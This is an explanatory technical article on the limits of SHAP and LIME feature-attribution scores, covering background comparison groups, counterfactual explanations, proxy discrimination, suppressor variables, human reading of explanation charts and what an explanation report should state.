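A marginal SHAP score well above its seed noise shows that the model responds to the feature, but a score near zero doesn't show that the model ignores it. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses SHAP to explain a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features. For an hour with a prediction of 210 rentals, the time of day scored only +3. But a SHAP score is an average over separate comparisons with each background row, and the time of day had the largest score in over 60% of them. Its scores across the comparisons nearly cancelled out, probably because the time of day raised the prediction compared with quiet hours and lowered it compared with busy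 ones.

A feature that the model uses can still score zero because of KernelSHAP's ten-feature limit or LIME's bins. Conditional SHAP can't show whether the model uses a feature, because it can give nonzero scores to features that aren't among the model's inputs. It is quicker and safer to check the model's list of inputs, then vary the feature across its whole range in a few hundred real rows. If no prediction changes, the feature has no practical effect on the model's output.

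### Why this case and not a typical one?

SHAP is designed for this question, but the analyst has to decide which cases count as typical. Suppose a credit model's score is 2 × income + history, where history measures how good the applicant's credit record is. Both features are in standard deviations from the average applicant. The bank rejects someone with an income of −0.6 and a history of −1, whose score is −2.2. The SHAP scores depend on the comparison group (all figures invented):

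| Comparison group | Group's average income and history | SHAP score for income | SHAP score for history | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0, 0 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.2, 1 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Narrowly accepted applicants | 0.3, −0.4 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 |

Income is the main reason this applicant scored below the average applicant, but credit history is the main reason they scored below the average accepted applicant. Both explanations are correct, and they differ because accepted applicants earn only slightly more than average but have much better credit records.

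Merrick and Taly argue that the person asking for the explanation should choose this comparison group deliberately instead of leaving it to the software. If a grading program gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole class. By the same reasoning, a rejected applicant should hear how they differ from people who were only just accepted. In the example, that comparison ranks income first again.

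They tried this with a model of loan defaults that gave a high-income borrower a 28% risk. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts added 10 percentage points to the risk, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each added about zero. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, recently opened accounts added 11 points and the other three features added 2 or 3 each. The top reason stayed the same, but the other three features now counted against the borrower too.

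Even a well-chosen group can contain very different cases. In a model of who earns over $50,000, capital gains lowered one person's prediction by 3 points on average. Merrick and Taly clustered the background rows by the scores they produced and found that capital gains mattered mainly in comparison with 4% of the rows, where the feature lowered the prediction by 70 points. Against more than half of the rows, no feature scored more than 2 points either way. A small sample from the group also adds noise. With 100 background rows, the 95% interval for the time-of-day score in the bicycle model ran from −36 to +15 rentals.

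A lender that can choose the comparison group can also choose which reason it gives. To prevent this, the analyst should record the group, and why it fits the question, before computing any scores.

LIME's scores don't compare an applicant with a specified group. Without bins, LIME returns slopes of 2 and 1 for every applicant in the example. With its default bins, and if both features are normally distributed, it gives income about −0.9 and history about −1.7, so history ranks first even though no one chose accepted applicants as the comparison group. Giving LIME only accepted applicants as training data would move the bin edges, but LIME would still compare the applicant's bin with the other bins, not the applicant with the group.

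### What change would alter the decision?

Suppose the bank accepts anyone who scores at least 0. The applicant then needs 2.2 more points, which would take either 1.1 standard deviations more income or 2.2 standard deviations more history. None of the SHAP scores in the table gives these figures, and the comparison with accepted applicants gives history the larger score even though history would have to change more. LIME without bins does better because its scores are slopes, but they are reliable here only because the model is linear. For flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP scores can be no better than guessing for predicting how the output responds to a change in a feature.

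The analyst can instead run the model on altered inputs and look for small changes that reverse the decision about an applicant. Such a result is called a counterfactual explanation. The analyst should restrict the search to changes the applicant could actually make.

A change that reverses a model's decision may have no effect on the outcome the model predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. If a model used the behaviour to predict the condition, treating the behaviour would change the prediction but not the condition. Advice based on a counterfactual explanation therefore describes how to change the model's prediction, and whether following it would also help the person is a separate causal question.

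### Does the model rely on a protected trait through a proxy?

Merrick and Taly use an example in which a moving company's model recommends applicants for hiring. Half the applicants are men who are good lifters, 40% are men who aren't, and 10% are women who aren't. The first model in the table is theirs and hires every man. The second, added here, hires every good lifter and doesn't use the applicant's sex. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, explain why each model hired a man who lifts well.

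| Model | Marginal SHAP, sex and lifting | Conditional SHAP, sex and lifting | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires men | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| Hires good lifters | 0, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.47 | 56% | 0% |

Marginal SHAP correctly shows which input each model uses, while conditional SHAP wrongly suggests that half of the first model's decision rests on lifting. Neither set of scores shows that both models reject every woman, which is obvious from the hiring rates.

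A model can produce equal rates for two groups and still treat them differently. For example, it might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the two effects cancel. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test for this, the Equal Treatment Inspector, which trains a second model to predict the protected trait from the first model's Shapley scores alone. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first one treats the groups differently.

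That conclusion is broad, because the inspector will flag any linear model that uses a feature whose values differ between men and women. Each marginal SHAP score in such a model is just a rescaled feature value. A difference in working hours would be enough, even if everyone agreed that the employer may consider them. Ferrara proposes a way to test whether a difference remains between people who are alike in the features that the employer may consider. The test removes the part of both the ranking and the protected trait that those features explain, then checks whether the two remainders are related. In the thesis, Ferrara also warns that differences between small groups, such as older women from one minority, are often noise. The test should therefore take group size into account instead of applying one fixed threshold.

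### What is true of the world?

Many researchers use SHAP and LIME to draw conclusions about customers, patients or borrowers rather than about a model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used the two methods. They found that 42% clearly treated the scores as facts about the data, for example by saying that a feature with a positive score has a positive effect on the outcome. Another 15% could be read that way. The problem was no less common in leading journals, which published 76% of the offending papers and 73% of the whole sample.

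Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with a known linear rule for approval and trained a neural network that was 86% accurate. For 100 applicants, they checked whether the SHAP and LIME scores matched the true effects in sign, order and top features. Neither method did well, and SHAP did worse than LIME on all three measures. For one married applicant, SHAP gave marriage a negative score, although being married slightly helps under the true rule. SHAP also ranked late payments first, although credit score has the largest true effect.

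These results make SHAP look worse at describing the model than it is. The true effects in the test are slopes, which LIME without bins is meant to estimate but SHAP isn't. The applicant had no late payments, compared with an average of 12, so SHAP should give a positive score even though late payments count against an applicant. But the test is a fair criticism of the papers it covers, because the scores are interpreted as effects in them. Ragodos and colleagues found that dividing each SHAP score by the feature's distance from its mean helps, but it doesn't solve the problem, partly because the model may have learned the wrong relationship. They conclude that the scores are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means.

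Scores can mislead about the world even when the model is perfect, because of what statisticians call suppressor variables. A suppressor has no relationship with the outcome by itself, but it improves predictions by helping the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of patients who eat breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. Without the random noise in their version, the reading is

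glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes

where carbohydrate is in grams and diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, the average breakfast contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, and breakfast is unrelated to who has diabetes. The average reading is therefore 115. A model can recover the diagnosis exactly by rearranging the formula:

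diabetes = (glucose − 85 − 0.4 × carbohydrate) / 40

A patient without diabetes eats 110 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and gets a glucose reading of 129. Marginal SHAP gives glucose a score of (129 − 115) / 40, or +35 percentage points, and carbohydrate a score of −0.4 × (110 − 60) / 40, or −50 points. Together they lower the prediction from 15% to 0%. The carbohydrate score, the larger in size, is negative because the breakfast accounts for the high reading, which would otherwise point to diabetes. It could be misread as evidence that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

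Other versions of the scores have the same problem. If carbohydrate intake is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 grams, conditional SHAP gives each feature −7.5 points, and LIME without bins gives carbohydrate a slope of −25 points per standard deviation. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a similar two-feature model and found that all three methods assign importance to the suppressor, as do permutation importance and counterfactual explanations.

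Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that gives breakfast a score of zero, but it requires a diagram of what causes what. An easier check is to compare diabetes rates between patients who ate large breakfasts and those who ate small ones, and this would show no difference. However, Martin and Haufe point out that looking at one feature at a time misses features that matter only in combination. For example, if the outcome depends on whether two coin flips match, neither flip predicts it alone.

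Suppressors also make it harder to use scores to find faults in a model. In the example from the first section, a patient ID near the top of the list pointed to a real flaw. But *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that a doctor who sees a high score for something unrelated to the disease may wrongly reject a sound model. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks on images. A model may use a watermark as a shortcut to the answer or to cancel out noise, and the scores look alike in both cases. Testing the model on images without the watermark helps to distinguish the two uses, because accuracy usually drops when the model loses a shortcut but may not when it loses a suppressor.

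The same ambiguity affects protected traits. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model uses age to estimate each patient's normal blood pressure, so age gets a high score. Deleting age to make the model fairer could make it less accurate and make its predictions depend on age, since older patients would then look sicker.

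It isn't clear how often this happens. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are widespread in real data, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says their effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate. A surprising feature at the top of the list is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough reason to reject the model.

### How people read the scores

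In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and co-authors (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

More recent studies suggest that many people barely look at explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people online to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI system that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Most also saw feature scores, shown as highlighted data, text or a bar chart. In one round, the explanation included a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who received it missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds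 on their final choice.

The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the system agreed with everyone's first choice. Participants did take about three times as long with a bar chart as with no explanation, and about four times as long with text. They took roughly half as long when the system agreed with them. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the system's suggestion, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped. The figures include people who saw no explanation, and following the system every time would have given 73%.

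How a chart presents the scores also matters. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's output from five features. Some saw signed SHAP or LIME scores, some saw only the positive scores, and some saw none. People with signed scores did significantly better than people with none, and slightly better than people with only positive scores. The researchers fitted models of human reasoning to the answers and inferred that people ignored the explanation in 22% to 35% of the sessions with only positive scores. In another 3% to 7%, people seemed to look for patterns in the scores without considering the feature values.

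Predicting the output from signed scores is partly arithmetic, since a reader can add up the bars on each side and see which total is larger. People who had practised with either kind of score also did better when the scores were hidden, which is better evidence of learning. But the study excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so its results probably overstate how well the general public would do. They are also weak evidence about professional reviewers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or online workers. For now, it seems sensible to show signed scores, state the comparison group in words next to the chart, and not assume that a human reviewer will catch errors just because an explanation is shown.

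### What an explanation report should state

The EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, according to the passage that Haufe and colleagues quote. The passage doesn't name a method, so a chart of SHAP or LIME scores isn't proof of compliance.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a ten-item checklist for reporting scores, with a filled-in example for a credit model with 14 features. The example takes only a few lines, and it states the output, the background data and the value function. But it claims that there is no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact, although it uses 1,000 background rows and another 1,000 could give different scores. It also leaves out the software version. For SHAP or LIME scores on a table, a reviewer needs at least the following:

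- The question that the scores should answer, the model and the instance.
- The method, library and version, including the TreeSHAP mode.
- The output scale (probability, log-odds or something else), and whether the chart shows signed, absolute or rescaled scores.
- The background data for SHAP: which group the rows come from, why that group fits the question, how many rows there are and how the analyst selected them. For LIME, the equivalent is the training data that the analyst supplied.
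- LIME's bin edges, or a statement that binning was off, along with the kernel width and whether the copies centre on the instance.
- The number of coalitions or copies, and any limit on how many features can get a nonzero score.
- The number of seeds, whether they also controlled the choice of background rows, and how much each score moved between runs.
- The features that are strongly related, and what the analyst did about them: marginal or conditional SHAP, the estimator for conditional SHAP, and any grouping.
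- The tests and their results, including those that went badly. These might be what-if changes to the top features, a deletion test with its replacement rule, LIME's surrogate fit, or a rerun on a model with random weights. If the scores barely change in that rerun, they can't be describing what the real model learned.
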